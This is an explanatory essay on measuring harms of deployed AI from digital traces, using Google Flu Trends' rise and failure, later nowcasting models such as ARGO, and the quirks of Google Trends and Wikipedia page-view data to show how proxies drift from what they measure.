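# Tracking the harms of deployed AI with search, app and platform data

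## What are digital traces, and how might they reveal harm from AI?

A digital trace is a record that people leave as a by-product of using a digital service, such as a search, a post, a chat log or a payroll entry. Researchers have used traces to estimate how many people have influenza and to track the public mood hour by hour. Since ChatGPT launched in late 2022, they have also searched traces for signs that AI systems in everyday use are harming people, such as users becoming dependent on chatbots, picking up false beliefs or losing work. Many traces appear within minutes of the behaviour they record, well before any survey or official statistic. But nobody kept them to measure harm, and it is easy to infer more from them than they support.

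Forum posts about a chatbot outage are a small example of how digital traces might reveal harm. CharacterAI lets people talk with AI characters, and a Reddit forum about it has about 2.5 million users. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, puts normal traffic on the forum at about 33 posts an hour. During an outage on 10 June, posting jumped to more than 30 times that rate. Many of the posts written during outages described anxiety, restlessness, lost sleep or neglected responsibilities.

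That is reasonable evidence that some users missed the service badly, but poor evidence of how many did. Thirty times 33 is roughly 1,000 posts in an hour, so even if a different person wrote each one, only about one forum member in 2,500 posted. The count leaves out dependent users who were distressed but didn't post, and it includes people who only wanted to know whether the site was down for everyone. The rate also depends on the denominator, which is the total (of users, messages, posts or workers) by which an analyst divides a count. The number of people who tried to open the app in that hour would be a better denominator than the forum's membership, but only the company has it.

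The posts are a proxy for dependence, meaning that an analyst measures them in place of dependence itself. To find out how good the proxy is, the analyst needs a reference measure, which is a slower, more trusted measure of the same thing, such as a clinical record, an official statistic or a probability survey (one that picks respondents at random from the whole population). AISI has something close to this for a related quantity, the emotional use of AI. In its survey of 2,028 people, whom it selected to match the UK census, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. These figures have a proper denominator, but they measure use and do not show how many of the daily users would be distressed to lose it.

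### The case for watching AI after release

Developers test their models before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, explains why that is not enough. Most tests take place in controlled settings, which leave out what real people do with a product, and a model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions.

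Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that risk ultimately comes from use, so testing before release cannot fully predict it. They draw on medicine as one example of how to monitor it. The US Food and Drug Administration tracks a drug's effects across the population, links them to what individual doctors observe, and can then add a warning label or withdraw the drug. For AI, they want governments to gather three kinds of information: which industries and applications use a model (usually held by the companies that host models), what people do with each application (held by its developer), and incidents and wider effects (found in incident reports, surveys and indicators such as employment rates). They also list a model's minutes of downtime per month as something a government might request, because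 outages do more damage as reliance grows. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the information in the same way and notes that both the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and NIST's guidance on generative AI call for monitoring after release.

Stein and colleagues expect that analysts who combine all this with economic indicators and surveys could infer causal connections between AI and its impacts, which seems optimistic. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports on the harms of generative AI to the information environment in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Only nine claimed to measure any impact, and all nine were one-off laboratory experiments on narrow topics. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues conclude that the field needs observational data,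 such as digital traces, from the places where people use or encounter AI, but they are much more cautious than Stein and colleagues about how far such data can establish causes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats how to learn about AI's impacts from usage data as an unsolved research problem.

### Who keeps the records

In his textbook *Bit by Bit*, the sociologist Matthew Salganik defines a trace as a by-product of everyday actions such as clicking a link, making a call or paying by card. Zilinsky (2023), in *Digital trace data*, suggests that this definition may mislead, since people post comments on purpose. The objection is fair, and it matters for harm because a person who writes about their distress on a forum has an audience in mind, while a person who types a query into a search box mostly does not. The forum post is a by-product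 only in the sense that its author was not trying to supply a measurement.

A search engine records what people typed, when, and roughly where. These records include worries people wouldn't tell anyone, but they don't show why someone searched. A search for "chatbot addiction" could come from a frightened user, a parent, or a student writing an essay.

AI companies hold the conversations themselves, which are more detailed than anything outsiders have. But their logs don't cover what users do after a conversation or with a rival's product. For example, a company can see that someone asked about stopping a medicine, but not whether they stopped taking it. Some use leaves no central log at all because, as Stein and colleagues point out, people can run an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its trained parameters) on their own hardware.

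App and browser trackers, including web-traffic firms such as SimilarWeb, record which services people open across many companies, and often for how long. They generally do not capture what people say to a chatbot, so an hour of getting homework help from it looks the same in the data as an hour of confiding in it.

Social platforms hold what people choose to tell others, plus counts of views and shares, but they don't cover people who stay quiet. When the suspected harm is AI-written material, an analyst also has to identify which material AI wrote. Lai and colleagues found that six of the seven scenarios at their workshop depended on detection methods whose accuracy is still disputed.

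Employers, payroll firms, job sites and freelance marketplaces record hires, vacancies, contracts and pay. These records measure harm more directly than any of the other sources, because a lost job is itself a harm, but they seldom include the reason the job was lost.

Salganik groups government files, such as tax records and death registers, with digital traces. Analysts often use these files as reference measures, so whether a record counts as a trace or a reference measure depends partly on how they use it.

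### From use to harm

Several steps separate the use of an AI system from harm, and evidence about one step is not evidence about the next. Use means that a person or firm runs the system. Exposure is how much contact someone has with what the system produces or does. That person may be the user, or a reader or worker who has never opened a chatbot. An effect is the difference between what happens with exposure and what would have happened without it. Harm is an effect that leaves someone worse off, so identifying it requires a standard for what counts as worse.

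| Link | Dependence | False beliefs | Job loss | Where the records are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Someone talks to a companion chatbot | Someone generates a false article | A firm starts translating with AI | AI companies, app and browser trackers |
| Exposure | The talks grow to hours a day | A reader comes across the article | A freelance translator's clients can now use a machine | AI companies, trackers, social platforms |
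| Effect | The user sleeps less than they otherwise would | The reader believes something they otherwise would not | The translator gets fewer commissions than they otherwise would | Freelance and job sites, payrolls; searches and posts give indirect hints |
| Harm | The user's health or relationships suffer | The reader refuses a treatment they need | The translator's income falls and does not recover | Mostly clinical records, surveys and official statistics |

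Most of the plentiful data belong at the top of the table, while most of what people worry about is at the bottom. Data at the top can be a poor guide to what happens at the bottom. AISI found that 32% of UK chatbot users had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. But in its experiment, conversations with AI raised belief in true claims, and lowered belief in false ones, by almost exactly as much as ordinary internet searches did.

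Labour economists use "exposure" to mean potential use of AI rather than actual contact with it. An AI exposure score estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone has tried. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) criticise such scores for ignoring the economic, legal and social factors that decide whether and how fast firms adopt AI. They add that it remains unclear whether a high score is good or bad for workers in that occupation. An exposure score would come before the first row of the table above.

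### Noticing, counting and attributing

Someone monitoring AI might want to notice a new harm, estimate how common a harm is, or show that AI caused it. These tasks are easy to confuse, but they need quite different evidence.

Noticing a possible harm takes less evidence than any other use of digital traces. A handful of genuine cases can justify a closer look even if nobody knows how common they are, and a false alarm does little harm if someone checks it before acting. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) applied a monitoring method to Reddit posts and found statistically meaningful growth in emotional engagement from October 2024, long before OpenAI took any public action on its product's effects on emotional health. The analysis was retrospective, which is easier than spotting a change as it happens. But the usual alternative, incident monitoring, has its own weakness. One participant in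 the workshops that informed the NIST report by Rao and colleagues complained that it depends heavily on news coverage. If so, a harm that no journalist reports may never reach the database.

Estimating how common a harm is requires a good denominator, a way to tell real cases from lookalikes, and some knowledge of who is missing from the data. Post counts are especially misleading. Salganik notes that some Twitter users post hundreds of times as often as others, so a large volume of posts may come from a small group. According to Computer Weekly, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of harms remain limited for the vast majority of AI risks.

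Attributing harm to an AI requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. The usual obstacle is a confounder, a factor that affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Loneliness, for example, might lead people to companion apps and also make them unhappy. Heavy users would then be unhappier than light users even if the apps did nothing. The Carnegie workshop used the example of evacuations. Officials can count who left a disaster zone and who stayed, but people also stay because the order never reached them, because they cannot afford to go, or because they have pets or a disabled relative. An analyst would have to account for all these reasons before blaming an AI-written rumour.

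Lai and colleagues therefore ask four questions about any study of this kind: how it detects that AI was involved, what baseline it measures change against, whether the setting is controlled or sprawling, and how it accounts for other influences. Researchers can answer all four fairly well in a hospital that logs its doctors' use of AI. If a patient consults a chatbot at home and tells nobody, researchers can't detect that AI was involved. With jobs data, the main difficulty is accounting for other influences. The review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reports a 13% cut in hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 at US companies that adopted AI, and effects smaller than 1% in Denmark. AI may have had different effects in the two countries, or something else may have affected young American workers at the same time.

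### Records made for another purpose

Digital traces are still useful for monitoring. Salganik lists ten common features of "big data", his term for business and government records, and three of them generally help research. The sources are big, so rare events turn up in them. They are always on, so an analyst can look at the weeks before anyone thought to ask a question, or produce a nowcast, which is an estimate of the present value of something whose official figure arrives later. They are also nonreactive, meaning that people mostly behave as they would if no researcher were interested. One economist used the racist terms in people's search queries to compare racial animus across regions of the United States, though few people would have admitted to such animus in an interview.

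Surveys depend on what people notice, remember and are willing to tell. Jackson's *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators* describes a survey that asks people in many countries every two months, among other things, whether they know anyone who has lost a job to automation. The answers are a useful record of perceptions, but a respondent may not know why a neighbour was out of work. A payroll entry at least shows the date the pay stopped. Digital traces can still be incomplete, because people choose what to post even when no researcher is questioning them. Salganik quotes an interviewee who did have problems but was "just not putting them on Facebook".

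The other seven features generally cause trouble. The data tend to be incomplete, inaccessible, nonrepresentative, drifting, algorithmically confounded, dirty and sensitive. Salganik says many of these problems arise because companies and governments collect the data to provide services, make a profit or administer laws, and researchers have to repurpose them. He would choose Twitter for an hourly measure of mood. For long-term changes in political attitudes, he would choose the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, because Twitter does not sample its users carefully or work hard to keep its data comparable from year to year.

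Incompleteness is the feature that matters most for proxies. Traces usually lack demographic details and people's behaviour on other platforms. They also often lack a good measure of the concept being studied, which is the hardest gap to fix. Salganik recommends restating a finding in terms of the data behind it. "More intelligent people earn more" is still convincing if the data show that people with higher scores on an established reasoning test have higher incomes on their tax returns, but not if they show that Twitter users who use longer words mention luxury brands more often. Even a trillion tweets would not fix that. Restated in the same way, "users are addicted to their AI companions" becomes "posts on one forum rose thirtyfold while the service was down".

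He also advises researchers to imagine the ideal dataset and compare it with the one they have. For dependence on AI companions, the ideal data might come from a study that follows a random sample of people from before they first try one, gives a randomly chosen group of them access, records their use of every such service, and includes a clinician's assessment every few months. Forum posts are available sooner than such data but have few other advantages.

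Algorithmic confounding, Salganik's term for patterns that the goals of a system's designers introduce into its data, is harder to spot than a missing variable. Researchers once found an oddly large number of Facebook users with about 20 friends, because Facebook encouraged people with few connections to add more until they reached 20. Salganik compares research on such platforms to watching people in a casino, where one can learn something about human behaviour but must take into account how the casino was designed. Similarly, a chatbot that began to end each reply with a question could lengthen conversations whether or not its users had grown more attached to it. Outsiders often cannot check for such effects, because companies keep their systems private and change them constantly. Salganik mentions algorithmic confounding as one possible explanation for the gradual breakdown of Google Flu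 Trends, which used search queries to estimate current flu levels, but says the secrecy of Google's search algorithm made this explanation hard to assess.

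## Why did Google Flu Trends fail?

Google Flu Trends was a free service that ran from 2008 to 2015, first for the United States and later for more than two dozen countries. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already had a reference measure. Every week, thousands of doctors' practices and clinics tell the CDC how many of their patients have a flu-like illness, and the CDC publishes the total as a share of all visits. Its figures came out one to two weeks late, while Google's took about a day.

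The secrecy that Salganik complains of makes it hard to say why Google Flu Trends went wrong. But the CDC's figures show when it went wrong and by how much, and most of the later repair came from using those figures.

### How Google built the model

In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg and colleagues (2009) described a method that required no knowledge of flu. They counted weekly searches for each of the 50 million most common queries in the United States between 2003 and 2008. They divided each count by the total number of searches made in the same place that week, so that growth in Google's traffic would not look like an epidemic.

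Next, for each query and each of the CDC's nine regions, they fitted a model that predicted the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness from that query alone. They held back a quarter of the weeks at a time to check the predictions. A query scored well if its predictions correlated with the CDC's figures across all nine regions. In total, they fitted 450 million models.

The team ranked the queries by score and added them one at a time, starting with the highest, checking the fit at each step. The fit was best with 45 queries and dropped steeply after the 81st, "oscar nominations". "High school basketball" was also in the top 100, since the basketball season coincides with the flu season.

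Finally, they added the 45 queries into a single variable and fitted one equation:

$$\operatorname{logit}(I(t)) = \alpha \cdot \operatorname{logit}(Q(t)) + \varepsilon$$

Here $I(t)$ is the share of doctor visits in week $t$ that are for flu-like illness, $Q(t)$ is the share of searches that match one of the 45 queries, $\alpha$ is a multiplier estimated from the data, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The function $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln(p/(1-p))$ turns a share into log-odds. For example, a share of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, whose logarithm is about −3.9. If $\alpha$ were 1, doubling the odds that a search was about flu would double the predicted odds that a visit was. The equation used the same $\alpha$ for every region and week, and it did not include the previous week's level of flu.

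The estimates had a mean correlation of 0.90 with the CDC's figures for the weeks used to fit the model, and 0.97 for 42 later weeks set aside for testing. But the team did not offer the model as a replacement for ordinary surveillance. They warned that a drug recall could cause a false alarm. They also warned that searches by worried but healthy people might make the estimates too high in a pandemic, but in the first pandemic that followed, the estimates were much too low.

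### Too low in 2009, too high from 2011

In spring 2009, Google Flu Trends barely detected a new strain of H1N1 influenza (swine flu) as it spread through the United States. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) found that Google's estimates of how far flu-like illness rose above its usual seasonal level were 30 to 40 times too low. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, while Google's estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%.

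Staff at Google and the CDC investigated and reported in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) that complications of flu, such as pneumonia and bronchitis, accounted for 48% of the search volume in the model, and symptoms of flu itself for only 8%. During the pandemic, people searched for the complications less than expected for the amount of illness. Searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track the official figures closely, while searches for "symptoms of bronchitis" fell behind. The model could not give more weight to the first and less to the second, because it had already added them together. Santillana (2014) considers this a basic flaw of the method, which treats all the queries as though they behaved alike.

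Google replaced the model in September 2009 with one that used about 160 queries. Searches about flu symptoms made up 69% of their volume. The new model's estimates for the spring wave had a correlation of 0.95 with the official data, compared with 0.29 for the old model's, but Google's engineers had fitted the new model to that wave. The autumn wave was a fairer test, and the new model did reasonably well. Its national estimates peaked in the right week, though Olson and colleagues found that they missed about a quarter of the excess illness.

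Then the estimates began to run high. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) report in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that Google's figure was above the CDC's in 100 of the 108 weeks between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013. The press noticed in early 2013, when *Nature* reported that Google was estimating more than double the official share of doctor visits. According to Olson and colleagues, Google's estimate for that winter peaked at 10.6% and the CDC's at 6.1%. Google's peak was only 1.7 times the CDC's, but it came three weeks later, so the gap in a single week could be wider. Over the whole season, Google's estimate of the excess illness was 2.68 times the official one.

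High correlations hid these errors. In 2012–13 the R² between the two series, a measure of how closely they move together, was 0.90. Google's estimates rose and fell at roughly the right times but by far too much. For the spring of 2009, Olson and colleagues calculate a national R² of 0.91, although the model had detected no epidemic. Cook and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.29 over nearly the same months. They started counting about a month earlier and left out two weeks of intense news coverage, which may account for the difference. If so, a few weeks of data can change the correlation so much that it is a poor way to judge a monitor. Olson and colleagues recommend also checking when an epidemic starts, when it peaks and how much illness it causes in total.

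Google revised the model again in 2013, mainly to dampen sudden spikes that it attributed to news coverage. The estimates came down, but Lazer and colleagues found they were still above the CDC's in 23 of the next 31 weeks, with a peak about 30% too high. Google revised the model once more in 2014, then closed the service in August 2015 without giving a reason.

### Overconfidence, or a changing search engine?

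Lazer and his co-authors gave two explanations for the failure in *Science* in March 2014. One was "big data hubris", their term for assuming that a very large dataset can replace traditional data collection when it can only add to it. Google's engineers had searched 50 million terms for those that best fitted 1,152 data points (128 weeks in each of nine regions). With so many terms, some will match the flu season by chance, as searches about high school basketball did, and that match should have been a warning.

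This diagnosis explains the 2009 error well. The engineers had fitted the model only to winter flu, so it had learned a good deal about what Americans search for in winter, and the pandemic began in spring. The diagnosis explains the later errors less convincingly. When a chance match breaks down, the estimates could be wrong in either direction, but these were too high almost continuously for two years.

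The hubris charge also covers a simpler mistake, for which there is strong evidence. Google used the CDC's data to build the model but not to run it, so its errors were predictable. If the estimate was too high one week, it would probably be too high the next. The *Science* article reported that three-week-old CDC data gave a better estimate of current flu than Google did. Google's mean absolute error, the average size of its misses, was 0.486 percentage points. A model that used only older CDC figures and the time of year had an error of 0.311, and one that combined these with Google's estimates had an error of 0.232.

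The other diagnosis was "algorithm dynamics". Google's engineers were constantly changing the search engine for commercial reasons, and each change could alter what people searched for even if their health had not changed. In June 2011 Google said it had begun suggesting additional search terms, so a person who typed something general about flu might see a suggestion to search for treatments. In February 2012 it said it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough, which could have led more of them to look up the difference between flu and a cold.

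Both changes would raise the number of flu-related searches, and the long run of overestimates began two months after the first announcement. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, also rose and fell with Google's errors. This evidence is suggestive but circumstantial. Google never published the roughly 160 queries in the model it was then using, so nobody outside the company could check whether they included the affected searches.

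Google's engineers instead thought that heavy news coverage in the winter of 2012–13 had led people without flu to search for it. Lazer and colleagues doubt this. The bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the 2009 pandemic also received enormous coverage without producing errors like these, and Google's chart of news volume seems to begin only in 2010, after both. They also point out that coverage in 2012–13 cannot explain errors in 2011–12. In the first week of 2012, Google's estimate was already about 65% too high. Few people noticed because there was little flu that winter, so the error in percentage points was about a fifth of what it would be a year later.

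They may be too quick to dismiss news coverage as a cause, though. Cook and colleagues labelled two weeks of 2009 "erratic" and left them out of their accuracy figures because of the media attention. In *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) describe a rival model that used its own set of search terms and also missed the peak of the 2012–13 season, which they blame on an unprecedented surge in searching. Some lasting change probably pushed the estimates up from 2011, and a burst of worried searching then raised them further in the winter of 2012–13.

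We can't be more definite about why Google Flu Trends failed, partly because Google made its record so difficult to check. Lazer and colleagues found that a file labelled as the 2009 model's past estimates actually contained the 2008 model's. They could confirm this only from an old copy of the website in the Internet Archive. For 6 October 2013, Google's main data page gave an estimate of 1.405% of doctor visits, while the file of back data, supposedly from the same model, gave 0.328%. They tried to ask Google about this but could find nobody to answer.

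### Putting the official data back in

Modelers can correct a persistent error without knowing which explanation for it is right, as long as they keep comparing the model's estimates with the official figures.

The model in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* combines Google's current figure with the CDC's figure from two weeks ago, the time of year, and the size of Google's errors two and three weeks ago to estimate this week's flu. If Google's recent figures were too high, the model lowers Google's latest figure. In the 2013–14 season, Google's newly revised model had a mean absolute error of 0.211 percentage points. A model using only past CDC figures and the time of year was about as good, at 0.233, and the combined model reached 0.085. Thirty weeks of national data were too few to make these differences statistically significant, but the combined model's advantage was clear across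 the ten federal health regions.

Yang and colleagues went further and discarded Google's single variable altogether. Their model, ARGO (short for "autoregression with Google search data"), gives each search term its own weight:

$$F_t = c + \sum_{k=1}^{52} a_k F_{t-k} + \sum_{m=1}^{100} b_m S_{m,t} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $F_t$ is the log-odds of the CDC's figure for week $t$, and $c$ is a constant. The first sum covers the CDC's figures for the previous 52 weeks, with a weight $a_k$ for the figure from $k$ weeks ago. The second sum covers 100 search terms, where $S_{m,t}$ is the logarithm of the search volume for term $m$ in week $t$ and $b_m$ is its weight. The last term, $\varepsilon_t$, is the error.

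ARGO re-estimates all these weights every week from the most recent 104 weeks of data. Ordinary regression would fail because there are more weights than weeks, so ARGO adds a penalty for large weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero. In an average week it kept 14 of the 100 search terms. It often gave no weight to terms like "basketball standings" and "march vacation", which were on the original list.

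Yang and colleagues compared several methods from March 2009 to July 2015. They divided each method's error by the error from a crude baseline, repeating the CDC's figure from the week before. A ratio above 1 means the method was less accurate than that baseline.

| Method | Error, 2009–2015 | Error, 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat last week's CDC figure | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Google Flu Trends | 2.216 | 4.451 |
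| Weighted CDC figures from the last three weeks | 0.957 | 1.191 |
| The same, plus Google's estimate | 0.912 | 1.279 |
| ARGO | 0.608 | 0.687 |

Google's error was more than twice that of simply repeating the last official number, and over three and a half times ARGO's. (These are root mean square errors, which give extra weight to large misses, so the winter of 2012–13 accounts for much of Google's total.)

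Searches still helped to track changes in flu. Yang and colleagues also measured how well each method followed the change from one week to the next. The correlation was 0.706 for Google Flu Trends and 0.758 for ARGO, but only 0.385 for the model that used three weeks of CDC figures alone. Past official data give a good idea of the level of flu but are slow to reflect changes in it. Search volume changes sooner, but sometimes for reasons other than flu.

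ARGO also made mistakes. Its estimate was too low in the first week of the 2009 outbreak because flu levels in past seasons did not point to an outbreak in May. It recovered the following week by giving more weight to searches and less to past flu levels. Yang and colleagues warn that an abrupt change to the search engine would also cause errors in ARGO's estimates, though they expect it to recover quickly.

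### Was the verdict too harsh?

Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, think that the service was useful. The CDC revises its figures for weeks as late reports come in, and most critics had compared Google's estimates with the final figures, which nobody had at the time. Kandula and Shaman measured both Google's estimates and the CDC's first release against the final figures. Excluding 2012–13, Google's mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of the first release, which is better than Google's reputation suggests. In 2012–13 it was about 33 times as large, and officials who relied on the service that winter would have been using those estimates.

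Their better argument is that Google's estimates were useful after correction. They trained a model on the previous three weeks of CDC and Google figures and used it to adjust Google's latest estimate. This reduced the mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, and the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first release. They did this in hindsight, but with the figures available each week, so Google could have done much the same. This is a defence of the search data more than of the service Google ran.

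Another reply to the *Science* article, *Twitter: big data opportunities* (Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze, 2014), defended Twitter as a source of data. The same researchers published detailed results a few months later in *Twitter Improves Influenza Forecasting* (Paul, Dredze and Broniatowski, 2014). Their software picks out tweets about health, then those about flu, and finally those in which someone seems to have flu and is not just discussing it. This last step directly addresses the problem of people searching because they are worried about flu, not because they have it. The software also learns from the content of tweets and not from past flu levels, so it has no opportunity to pick up unrelated terms, such as basketball, that follow the same seasonal pattern as flu.

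Paul and colleagues found that tweets alone did worse than a simple model based on the CDC's recent figures, but adding tweets to that model reduced the error of its nowcasts by 29.6%. Adding Google's estimates increased the error on average, mostly because of the 2012–13 flu season. When the researchers gave the model the CDC's final figures rather than the ones available at the time, adding tweets reduced the error by only about 6%. Fast data such as tweets are most useful while the official data are still incomplete, so a test that uses only final data will miss much of their value.

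Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, who wrote the *Science* article, agreed in their *Response* (2014) that Twitter had scientific potential and unusually open data, and said that the problems of Google Flu Trends were not inherent to big data. But they noted that Twitter's users and the ways they used it had changed markedly within a few years, that the company kept adjusting what it promoted, and that people could pay for large numbers of bots to post. They also cited a study in which tweets about zombies were a moderately good indicator of flu, which suggests that a trace can pass a weak test for no good reason. They asked for public replication and regular recalibration before anyone relied on tweets. Paul and colleagues had data from only three flu seasons, too few to settle the matter.

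### Later disease nowcasts

Most later work uses searches to supplement official data, and they have done fairly well in that role. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports that adding Google's estimates to past flu levels reduced the error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how many weeks of data the model learned from. Paul and colleagues had found that the same estimates made predictions worse. One likely reason the results differ is that the adaptive model kept updating the weight it gave Google's estimates, so it could rely less on them after they had been inaccurate. *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* describes how forecasters also used Google's figures for weeks that the CDC had not yet published. Kandula and Shaman found that corrected Google estimates improved forecasts up to four weeks ahead in all but two regions.

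Google now offers search data and leaves the modelling to others. Its public tool, Google Trends, gives the volume of a search term relative to all searches, on a scale from 0 to 100. These numbers are rougher than those Google's engineers had. Yang and colleagues downloaded data for the same terms on 25 days in April 2015, and the figures changed between downloads. Researchers have still tried the tool on many conditions. *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* cites work in which searches about the common cold correlated with asthma cases and helped forecast hospital admissions for asthma.

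COVID-19 posed a harder problem than any of the flu seasons covered by these results. It causes fever and cough, so searches for those symptoms could come from people with either disease or from frightened people with neither. The CDC's reference measure had the same weakness, because it counts a patient with a fever and a cough as having a flu-like illness whichever virus is responsible. The share of visits also depends on who decides to see a doctor. Cook and colleagues had seen a small effect of this kind in the first weeks of the 2009 flu pandemic, when people with mild symptoms were quicker to seek care.

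A model such as ARGO would adjust to the new figures within weeks, but it would then estimate flu and COVID-19 together. The flu results here all come from seasons up to 2014–15, so they are not evidence that search-based nowcasts worked during the pandemic.

### Most AI harms have no weekly count

All of these repairs relied on the CDC. Olson and colleagues observe that Google set up its service in places that already had good flu surveillance, so there was always other data to correct it against. Most harms from AI have no comparable data. The nearest equivalent for dependence on chatbots is AISI's survey of emotional use, which gives only one reading for a whole year. No agency publishes a regular count of people who believe something false because of AI. Governments publish monthly employment figures, but these don't record which jobs were lost to AI.

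An occasional survey cannot supply enough data for the kind of correction ARGO makes. ARGO is trained on 104 official readings, or two years of weekly data. A quarterly survey would take 26 years to supply as many, and chatbots and their users would have changed greatly by then. A less demanding model could work with fewer readings, but it would take longer to detect drift, a change in the relation between the trace and what it is supposed to measure.

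Errors are also harder to see without a count. Google estimated that the winter of 2012–13 was by far the worst flu season in over a decade, but the CDC's figures showed that it was moderately severe. There are no such figures to consult for chatbot dependence, so someone who sees posts about it double over a winter cannot tell from the posts alone whether dependence has doubled too.

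## How can a trace change when the harm has not?

The number of posts about chatbot dependence that an analyst counts depends on four things, only one of which is how common dependence is among users:

$$C = U \times h \times r \times k$$

Here $C$ is the number of posts or other traces counted, $U$ is the number of people who use the AI system, $h$ is the share of users it harms, $r$ is the chance that a harmed user leaves a trace, and $k$ is the share of those traces that the analyst captures.

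Suppose a chatbot has a million users and 1% of them, or 10,000 people, become dependent on it. If 5% of those people post about it once on a forum and the analyst's software finds half of the posts, the count is 250. A year later the chatbot has 1.5 million users. News stories have made people more willing to talk about dependence, so 10% of dependent users now post. But the forum has restricted access to its data, so the software finds only 40% of the posts. The count is now 600, which is 2.4 times as high (1.5 × 2 × 0.8), although the share of users who are dependent is still 1%.

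Dividing by the number of users removes only part of the rise. The count per million users still goes from 250 to 400, because $r \times k$, the number of captured traces per harmed person, has gone from 0.025 to 0.04. Drift is a change in that product. It can also hide an increase in harm. If the harm rate doubles while the share of posts the software captures halves, the count stays flat.

The formula leaves out traces from people who have not been harmed, and these can increase for odd reasons. Pew Research Center (2026) excluded the article on Cleopatra from an analysis of Wikipedia page views because Google's voice assistant had inflated the article's views by using her as an example query.

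Salganik distinguishes drift in who uses a system, in how they use it, and in the system itself. A single change can involve all three. For example, Google changed its search system during its flu project by suggesting extra search terms, which altered how people searched.

### How Google Trends makes its index

Many studies of public concern about AI rely on Google Trends, which has a denominator that outsiders can't see. According to Google's FAQ, the company takes a sample of searches, divides the number for a given term by all searches in the same place and period, and scales the results from 0 to 100. For a single term, the calculation amounts to

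$$T_t = 100 \times \frac{n_t / N_t}{\max_s \, (n_s / N_s)}$$

where $n_t$ is the number of sampled searches for the term in week $t$, $N_t$ is the number of sampled searches for anything, and the bottom line is the term's highest share in any week on the chart.

Suppose a term accounts for 900 of 10 million searches. People then start taking simple questions to chatbots, so total searches fall by 10% to 9 million, while the term still gets 900. Its share rises by 11%, from 0.009% to 0.010% (1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11), and the line on the chart climbs from 90 to 100, although the number of searches for the term has not changed.

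The error could also go in the opposite direction. Gadget Hacks describes an internal Google experiment in which AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the ordinary results, raised usage by more than 10% for the kinds of query that trigger them. If total searches grew by 10%, a term that people searched for as often as before would seem to fall by about 9%. Google does not publish the total, so analysts cannot correct for it directly. Google suggests comparing a term with common ones, such as foods or the weather. If they all rise together, the total has probably changed. This check is rough because people may also be asking chatbots about food and the weather.

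Scaling can also change a trace, because a new peak becomes 100 and lowers every earlier value. A value shown as 80 last year may be shown as 40 this year. Terms with few searches appear as zero. Google also adds random noise to protect privacy, and warns that a one-off spike in a rare term may be only noise. This makes new harms harder to detect, since the name of a new harm starts out as a rare search term. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends* (2025) adds that Google's algorithm updates can change the level of a series, its noise and its number of zeros even when what people search for has not changed.

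In July 2025 Google (2025) announced a Trends API, which lets software request the data directly and keeps the same scale across requests. This removes the rescaling problem, but the total is still hidden. So far only testers selected by Google can use the API, and it covers only the past 1,800 days. By November 2027 that window will contain nothing from before ChatGPT, so anyone who wants a pre-ChatGPT baseline from the API will need to save it before then.

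Google has also changed the Trends website. In *An easier way to explore Search trends with Gemini*, Kalush (2026) announced a page where Google's AI model suggests up to eight terms to compare. The page also shows twice as many "rising" queries as before. PPC Land reports that it reached mobile browsers in April, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Trends Gains Explore Maps & Regional Breakdown* (2026) reports that new maps followed in August. A researcher who counts the rising queries about chatbots will find more of them after January 2026 because the page lists more, although the index itself does not appear to have changed.

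Changes in the method get less publicity. An old version of Google's FAQ does not mention AI. A later one says that Trends leaves out the internal searches of AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, and the latest adds the warning about noise. None gives the date the processing changed.

The search engine behind the index is changing too. On 19 May 2026 Google announced what it called its biggest redesign of search in over 25 years, with AI summaries at the top of the page, according to the blog post *"Disregard" Just Broke Google Search* (harumarx, 2026). That month Google also changed how it reports search terms from its AI features to advertisers (Osmundson, 2026, *Google Quietly Changed How Search Terms Are Reported For Some AI Queries*). Advertisers worry that they may now see Google's interpretation of a query instead of what the person typed.

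### Wikipedia's Brazilian readers

In May 2025 Wikipedia and its sister sites recorded 1.5 billion page views from Brazil that were counted as human, up from 275 million a year earlier. Worldwide, page views counted as human were up 9%. Wikimedia Foundation staff suspected bots and kept a public log of their findings, *Investigate rise in May 2025 Reader metrics* (2025).

The existing filter classed any visitor with fewer than ten page views as human before making its other checks, including one that caught visitors loading more than 30 pages a minute. The bots kept changing their apparent identity and viewed only a few pages under each one, in quick bursts, so the filter never applied that check to them.

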